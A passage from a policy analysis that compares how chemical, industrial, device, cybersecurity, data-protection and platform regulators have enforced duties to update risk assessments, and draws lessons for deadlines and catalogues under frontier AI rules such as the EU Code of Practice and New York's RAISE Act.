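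The EU Code's "reasonable amount of time" for updating a Model Report is about as vague as REACH's "without undue delay". The AI Office could set deadlines by type of finding, as the Commission did for REACH, since Signatories accept that they must follow its guidance. The REACH deadline for new knowledge of risks is six months, the same as the outer limit that the structure of Measure 7.6 suggests.

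Six months would still be too long for many findings, because a developer may replace a leading model within a year, whereas a chemical may be sold unchanged for decades. Attackers can also use a jailbreak as soon as it is published. Better deadlines would be thirty days for a jailbreak that defeats a safeguard the developer relies on and three months for a finding that requires new capability tests. A developer with an unusually difficult study could apply for more time, as long as it restricted the affected use in the meantime.

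A fixed period also gives companies a reason to wait until the last day. The Code partly avoids this, because a Signatory may not keep selling a model whose risks it can no longer show to be acceptable, even if it still has time to finish the report.

### Publishing a reference that reopens old permits

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires large factories, power stations and waste plants to hold a permit that limits their emissions. The limits are based on the "best available techniques" for each industry. A technique is "available" if operators could use it at reasonable cost, so a method that works only in a laboratory does not count.

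Officials at the Commission's research centre in Seville gather data from companies, national authorities and environmental groups, and draft a reference document for each industry. The Commission then adopts the main findings as a legally binding decision, called BAT conclusions, which gives the emission ranges that the best available techniques (BAT) achieve. Within four years of publication, the permitting authority must reconsider the permit of every plant whose main activity the decision covers and update it if necessary. The plant must comply by the same deadline.

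Earlier EU law had also required best available techniques and periodic permit reviews, but authorities only had to take the reference documents into account. The 2010 directive made the conclusions the basis for permits and set a review period that begins on the day they are published. Publication alone triggers the review, so nobody has to show that a plant's operator read the document or that the plant's techniques have become inadequate.

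The rules for large power stations stayed in place despite a successful court challenge. The Commission published its decision in August 2017 and gave plants until August 2021 to comply. Poland, which burned a lot of coal, took the Commission to court. In January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled the decision because the Commission had used the wrong voting rules, but kept it in force for up to a year to give the Commission time to replace it. The Commission adopted a new version that November.

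Operators can also seek an exemption if local conditions or a plant's technical characteristics would make compliance disproportionately expensive. Bulgaria granted one to a large coal-fired power station, and campaigners challenged it in court. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority must refuse an exemption that could contribute to a breach of air quality limits. A 2024 revision of the directive requires authorities to set the strictest limits a plant can achieve, and countries to provide for fines of at least 3% of an operator's EU turnover for the most serious breaches.

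The useful idea for AI is a dated official list. Each year, the AI Office could publish the methods it considers state of the art for testing hacking skill, biological knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks. Providers would then have a set time to check each model on sale against the new entries. That would largely settle whether a better test alone requires an updated report, and smaller companies would not have to survey the whole literature.

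A four-year limit would be too long for AI, however, because a test four years old in December 2026 would predate GPT-4. The Seville process can take several years for one industry, because it has to collect measurements from working plants and settle disputes between companies and governments. An AI list would need a much lighter process, perhaps expert review over a few weeks, and would therefore contain more mistakes.

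A list for AI would also have less reliable measurements to draw on. Sulphur dioxide from a power station is measured in an agreed unit, and two inspectors with working instruments will get similar readings. Scores on AI tests change with the prompts, the computing budget and the scoring rule, so a list could specify which tests to run long before it could specify what result is good enough.

Finally, an environmental authority can rewrite a permit on its own initiative, and a plant cannot lawfully operate without a valid permit. An AI provider has no permit, so a published list could oblige it to reassess a model but could not change the terms on which it sells the model. If the provider ignored the list, the AI Office would have to request its records, evaluate the model or open proceedings. A reference document would shorten those proceedings, because the AI Office would only have to show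 that the provider had not run a named test by a given date.

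## How cybersecurity, data protection and platform law enforce duties to keep up

Software security resembles frontier AI safety more closely than drug or chemical safety does, because outsiders constantly find flaws in products already in use and often publish them. Few security laws require a company to reassess its product when a flaw is published. Regulators have mostly relied on general duties, such as keeping security "reasonable", with mixed success.

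### The Jeep recall

On 21 July 2015 *Wired* published Andy Greenberg's account of driving a Jeep Cherokee on a highway while two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, controlled it over the internet from miles away. They got in through the car's radio and disabled the transmission. Three days later Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to update their software.

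The researchers had warned the company months earlier. The company had released a repair on 16 July, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. The recall turned an optional update into a campaign in which the company had to notify every owner and report its progress to the regulator.

US law requires a car maker to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, even if the defect has hurt nobody. Fiat Chrysler said it had found no defect and was issuing its recall out of caution. The chronology in its recall filing began in January 2014, when an outside security test found an open communications port on the radios. Because the five days run from the company's own determination, it could hold the finding for 18 months without an obvious breach. The EU Code's period for updating a Model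 Report starts when a signatory becomes aware of grounds for an update, and awareness is harder to postpone than a determination.

Fiat Chrysler faced pressure from its regulator as well as from publicity. Two days after the recall, the regulator announced a $105 million penalty for the company's mishandling of 23 earlier recalls. A carmaker with a clean record might have taken longer to issue the recall.

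### St. Jude's risk assessments

The FDA had a stronger case against St. Jude Medical, a maker of implantable heart devices, because it could compare the company's risk assessments with an outside report the company had paid for.

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, published a report on security flaws in the company's heart devices. St. Jude sued over what its president called "false accusations", according to DOTmed's *FDA warns Abbott on heart device battery, cybersecurity issues*. Abbott bought the company in January 2017, and FDA inspectors visited its California plant in February.

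The FDA's warning letter of 12 April 2017, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017), concerns a third-party security assessment that St. Jude had commissioned, dated 2 April 2014. St. Jude afterwards revised its own risk assessments for the implants and for Merlin@home, the monitor that patients keep at home, but according to the FDA it "failed to accurately incorporate" the findings. The revised ratings showed the remaining risks as acceptable, although the outside assessors had concluded that several were not adequately controlled.

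The FDA therefore criticized St. Jude for updating its documents in a way that did not reflect what the assessors had found. An AI developer could make the same mistake by adding an outside evaluation to a Model Report's list of references and leaving the risk estimate unchanged.

The assessors had also found that an attacker could exploit a universal unlock code built into the implants. St. Jude had included the code to allow emergency communication with a device, and its records listed it only as a way to reduce risk. The FDA faulted the company for not also assessing it as a hazard. An AI developer that gives trusted customers a way around its filters should watch for the same problem.

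St. Jude responded much faster to the Muddy Waters report. It revised its risk assessment and began releasing a repair on 7 December 2016, about 15 weeks after publication. The FDA still objected because St. Jude had done this outside its own corrective action procedure. The company approved the formal request to open a case only on 7 February 2017, the day the inspection began. It had not completed a full root-cause investigation, or confirmed that anyone had checked whether the repair worked and did not harm the device.

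Device makers must write procedures for corrective action and follow them, so the FDA could enforce St. Jude's own procedures against it, much as California's Attorney General can enforce a developer's framework under SB 53. But the FDA's regulations also require a risk analysis where appropriate, even if the company's procedures don't. SB 53 sets no such minimum for a model already on sale.

The FDA's letter to Abbott imposed no fine, but the agency warned that it would not approve high-risk devices reasonably related to the violations until Abbott corrected them. BioWorld reported that Abbott lost more than $1 billion in market value on the news, and that analysts worried more about delayed approvals than about the repairs. To create similar pressure, the AI Office would need to rely on its power to restrict a model.

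### Warnings that nobody acted on

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices data security through a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2013 it settled a case against the phone maker HTC over flaws that let other companies' apps read users' messages and record audio without permission. The FTC alleged, among other things, that HTC had no process for receiving and addressing reports from security researchers, which had delayed its repairs. HTC had to release patches, set up a security programme and accept independent assessments every two years for 20 years. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot seek one for a first breach of the ban.

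A company can have a process for receiving security reports that fails in practice. In a 2014 case against the cinema ticket seller Fandango, the FTC described how a researcher had reported a flaw through the company's customer service form. Because his message contained the word "password", the system sent him instructions for resetting his own and marked the matter as resolved. In both cases the FTC treated the lack of a working channel as part of the company's failure, not as an excuse.

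Equifax, a credit reporting agency, had a working channel for security warnings but still failed to act on one. On 7 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a free software package that many websites use, announced a critical flaw and released a fix. The US government's computer emergency team warned Equifax the next day. On 9 March the company's security staff emailed more than 400 colleagues, telling them to install the fix within 48 hours.

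Equifax did not install the patch on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files, and a scan a week later failed to find the flaw. In May 2017, attackers entered through that website and eventually took data on about 147 million people. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the states.

Equifax classified the finding correctly within two days and set a sensible deadline, but it did not check that staff had carried out the instruction everywhere. An AI developer can make the same mistake if it repairs a filter on its main product but forgets an older model or a version it sells through a cloud company.

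### An order too vague to enforce

In 2018 the FTC lost an important case against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which made a file with personal data on about 9,300 patients available on the software's network. The FTC had ordered LabMD in 2016 to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data.

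A federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck down the order. It reasoned that if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, the FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes a certain measure, and LabMD's expert that it does not. The order would give the judge no basis for choosing between them, so the judge could not fairly punish the company. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's past security had been unfair, and did not hold that the general ban itself was too vague.

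A vague duty may therefore be enough to justify a penalty for past conduct but too imprecise for an order about future conduct. An AI Office order telling a provider to keep its risk assessments "up to date" would invite the same objection, though EU courts would apply their own principles. An order that named the models, the finding, the tests to rerun and a deadline would be safer.

The FTC then made its orders more specific, listing measures such as staff training, access controls and encryption. Many of its newer orders also require a company to adjust its programme for anything it "knows or has reason to know" may affect the programme's effectiveness. This clause is close to a general duty to reassess, and it covers what the company should have known as well as what it knew. The clause is vague, but the list of concrete measures gives a court something definite to enforce.

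### What has counted as the state of the art in data protection

Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to adopt security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost of the measures.

In October 2020 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined British Airways £20 million under the GDPR. Attackers had entered the airline's network in June 2018 and later copied customers' payment details from its website. The breach affected about 430,000 people, and the airline didn't know about it until a third party alerted it in September.

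The regulator pointed to measures the airline should have taken, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, limiting users' access and simulating attacks, relying partly on guidance that official bodies had already published. It found that none of these measures would have involved excessive cost or technical barriers, and that some were available in the Microsoft operating system the airline already used. After considering the airline's arguments and the effects of the pandemic, the regulator set the final fine far below the £183 million it had proposed in 2019.

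France's regulator, the CNIL, dealt more directly with outdated methods when it fined the energy company EDF €600,000 in November 2022. That year, EDF was still protecting the passwords of more than 25,000 accounts with MD5, a method of scrambling data so that the original is hard to recover. The CNIL noted that MD5 had not been state of the art since 2004, the year researchers demonstrated a practical attack on it. The fine also covered breaches of the rules on marketing and customers' rights, so the share due to MD5 is unclear.

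Neither decision required a company to adopt the latest research. The airline lacked protections it could have bought or switched on, and EDF was 18 years behind. On the German ladder, the regulators enforced a standard closer to the generally accepted rules than to the forefront. An AI provider that misses a month-old preprint is in a much better position than either company, even though the Code is worded more strictly than the GDPR. A provider that still uses a filter design years after researchers broke it is in a similar position to EDF.

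### A catalogue of flaws with deadlines

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can give binding directives to civilian federal agencies, which must by law protect their systems in proportion to the risk. In November 2021 it issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which required these agencies to repair every flaw in a public catalogue by a set date. The directive targeted flaws that attackers were actively exploiting (CISA, 2021). To enter the catalogue, a flaw needed an identification number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear repair. Agencies normally had two weeks to repair new flaws and six months for flaws identified before 2021.

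Before the directive, an agency could argue that its own analysis rated a flaw as minor. The directive removed most of the room for such arguments, because an inspector then needed only the catalogue, the date and a scan of the agency's systems to check compliance.

CISA reported in 2023 that agencies had repaired more than 12 million instances of catalogued flaws, on average nine days faster than other flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. CISA later closed ten emergency directives because agencies had done the required work or the catalogue now covered it, HSToday reported.

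The record outside government is weaker. The directive did not bind private companies, although CISA urged them to follow it. CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop cited Verizon's finding that organisations dealt with only 26% of catalogued flaws. Tenable, a security company, says this figure covers flaws fully repaired in 2025 and was down from 38% the year before. The number of flaws may be part of the problem, since the officials also wrote that AI is vastly increasing the pace at which people discover them.

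On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced Directive 22-01 with Directive 26-04, which also revokes an older directive from 2019. The catalogue remains, but a listing is now only one of four factors that decide how urgent a repair is. According to ExecutiveGov, the others are whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies may defer low-risk repairs. In certain cases they must also check whether anyone broke in before the repair, according to CISA (2026).

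The AI Office could keep a similar catalogue for AI, sending providers a list of jailbreaks that independent testers had reproduced, with a date by which each provider must test its own models and report the result. Directive 26-04 shows that one deadline for everything becomes hard to sustain as the list grows, so each deadline should depend on what the jailbreak lets people do with a model.

The entry condition would have to change, though, because CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it, and a list for the gravest AI risks could not wait for a first attack. The AI list would also have to stay confidential, at least until providers had repaired their models. Providers might also treat anything missing from the list as unimportant, so it should add to the general duty to monitor research, not replace it.

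### The New York department that will administer the RAISE Act

New York's Department of Financial Services, whose office DIGIT will administer the RAISE Act, has the most relevant experience of any of these regulators. Its cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, has applied to banks, insurers and other licensed firms since 2017 and was the first of its kind in the United States, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Updates Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulation to Address AI Risks* (2024). Each firm must base its security programme on an assessment of its cyber risks. It must review and update that assessment at least once a year and "whenever a change in the business or technology" materially changes its cyber risk. GuidePoint Security's *Understanding and Taking Advantage of the NYDFS Risk Assessment Requirement* dates the yearly requirement to an amendment of November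 2023.

#### Whether a new AI model triggers an update

On 10 September 2026 the New York Department of Financial Services published guidance on cybersecurity risk assessments. Mondaq's *NYDFS Issues Extensive Guidance On Cybersecurity Risk Assessments* reports that events that may require an updated assessment include "adoption of or exposure to frontier AI model developments", changes in attackers' capabilities or techniques, and the exploitation of critical vulnerabilities. A bank may therefore have reason to reassess its risks when a company it has no dealings with releases a powerful model.

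This is a broad reading of the rule. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026) paraphrases the trigger as a change in the firm's own business or technology, and a new model that the firm does not use changes neither. But the regulation defines a risk assessment as incorporating "threat and vulnerability analyses", and a threat analysis that ignores a large improvement in attackers' tools is out of date. The yearly review would catch the problem eventually, so the dispute is about how long a firm can wait.

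The department says the guidance creates no new duties. But Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* points out that the department has cited earlier industry letters in its Part 500 settlements, so firms would be unwise to treat the guidance as optional. Two letters of 21 May 2026 had already warned about AI models that find and exploit flaws faster. National Law Review's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* predicts that examiners will ask whether a firm considered the recommended measures, recorded its reasoning and updated its assessment.

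#### Penalties for missing and inadequate assessments

The department brought its first enforcement action under Part 500 in July 2020, against the title insurer First American. In a December 2018 test, the company's own staff had found that anyone could view other customers' documents by changing a number in a web address. The company mistakenly rated the flaw as low risk, reviewed only a handful of the exposed documents and did not fix it until May 2019, when the journalist Brian Krebs was about to report on it. First American settled with the department for $1 million in 2023.

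Other penalties concerned the risk assessment itself. Residential Mortgage Services paid $1.5 million in 2021 after a routine examination found an unreported breach and no comprehensive risk assessment. EyeMed Vision Care paid $4.5 million in 2022 after a breach of an email account. The department found EyeMed's risk assessment inadequate and concluded that the company's yearly certifications of compliance were therefore improper.

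These companies had no proper assessment, rather than a good one that had become outdated. They had also broken other parts of the regulation, so the settlements do not show what the penalty would be for an outdated assessment alone. But the department lists failure to update after material changes among the common gaps its examiners find, so it could penalize that failure on its own.

Certification greatly increases the department's power. Every April, a firm's most senior executive and its head of information security must sign either a statement that the firm materially complied in the previous year or an admission that it did not. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years. Signing gives an executive a personal reason to check whether the risk assessment is current. A false statement is also a separate violation, and it is much easier to prove than poor security.

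#### The gap in the RAISE Act

From January 2027, the same department will supervise both the banks exposed to risks from new AI models and, through DIGIT, the developers that build those models. The department can already ask a bank why it did not update its risk assessment after a model came out or attackers found a new way to use one. The RAISE Act gives the department no equivalent rule for a developer whose model has not changed.

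An industry letter cannot fill this gap. The September guidance works because Part 500 contains a duty to update that the department can interpret. Under the RAISE Act, a letter could interpret a developer's duty to describe "any criteria that trigger updates" to its framework and give examples of good criteria, including outside research. A developer could ignore the examples without breaking a rule, but it would have to explain its choice to a regulator that tends to turn guidance into a benchmark.

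### Temu's risk assessment

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million because its 2024 assessment did not meet the Act's requirements. Slaughter and May calls it the second fine under the Act and the largest so far.

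According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service, "including public reports and testing". It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods and did not properly assess how its recommendation system and influencer promotions could spread them.

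Published research was therefore evidence that Temu should have used. In its announcement, the Commission does not name the reports it had in mind, but some were easy to find. In February 2024, for example, the trade association Toy Industries of Europe reported that it had bought 19 toys on Temu and that none fully complied with EU rules.

The Commission also had an independent testing organisation buy goods on the platform. A very high percentage of the chargers selected failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had parts that could come off and choke a child. The Commission used data from customs and market surveillance authorities as well. The same approach would suit a dispute over an AI evaluation, where the Commission can run the contested test itself. It could use the public report to show what the company could have known, and its own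 test to confirm the finding.

Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect the current state of its systems, according to NTD's *EU Fines Temu $232 Million*. The objection has some merit, because the Commission took 19 months to reach a decision after opening proceedings in October 2024, and a frontier model may be off the market after that long. But a fine for an old assessment still gives a company a reason to do the next one properly, and Temu also had to submit a plan for fixing its assessments by 28 August.

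Companies can sometimes avoid a fine by making binding commitments. Jahangir (2026) notes in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that AliExpress did this in June 2025 over its risk management, and that a trustee monitors the commitments. Similar commitments from an AI company could set its deadlines for responding to outside findings much more precisely than the Code does.

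The Digital Services Act does not require providers to reassess risk when new outside research appears, so a provider can leave a study published the day after one assessment until the next. The Code goes further on this point.

### What the regulators could prove

Regulators had the easiest task when the company had received a specific, datable warning and its own documents showed what it did next.

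| Company | Dated warning | Record of the response | What came before the regulator acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler | Outside security test, January 2014 | Chronology in its recall filing | *Wired* article |
| St. Jude | Commissioned assessment, 2 April 2014 | Revised risk assessments of 2014 and 2015 | Muddy Waters report and a recall of faulty batteries |
| Equifax | Government alert, 8 March 2017 | Email ordering a repair within 48 hours | Theft of data on 147 million people |
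| First American | Internal test, December 2018 | The mistaken low-risk rating | Krebs's article |
| Temu | Public reports and tests, by 2024 | The 2024 risk assessment | Complaints by consumer groups |

Only Temu's case depended on information that the company should have looked for. The other companies had the decisive finding in their own files, so regulators did not have to argue that they should have known about it. A dated private report to a developer is therefore likely to be much better evidence than a paper the developer might have read.

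St. Jude acted responsibly by commissioning an outside assessment, but the FDA then used it against the company. A lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to commission one. Regulators can counter this only by also making it a violation not to have the document, as New York does with risk assessments. The Code does so by requiring independent evaluations and a record of key decisions. The state AI laws largely do not, so developers in California and New York have less incentive to commission tests that might embarrass them.

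Most of these cases followed harm or publicity. That is partly because a supervisor who privately persuades a company to update its assessment produces no public order for outsiders to see. It is also because of how regulators find cases. The FTC has no examiners who visit companies regularly, and the FDA visited St. Jude's plant after a short seller's report and a battery recall.

The clearest exception is Residential Mortgage Services, where New York's examiners found both the missing assessment and the hidden breach during a routine examination. The AI Office's first requests for information asked providers how they monitor their models after release. These requests are closer to a bank examination than to an investigation after a breach.
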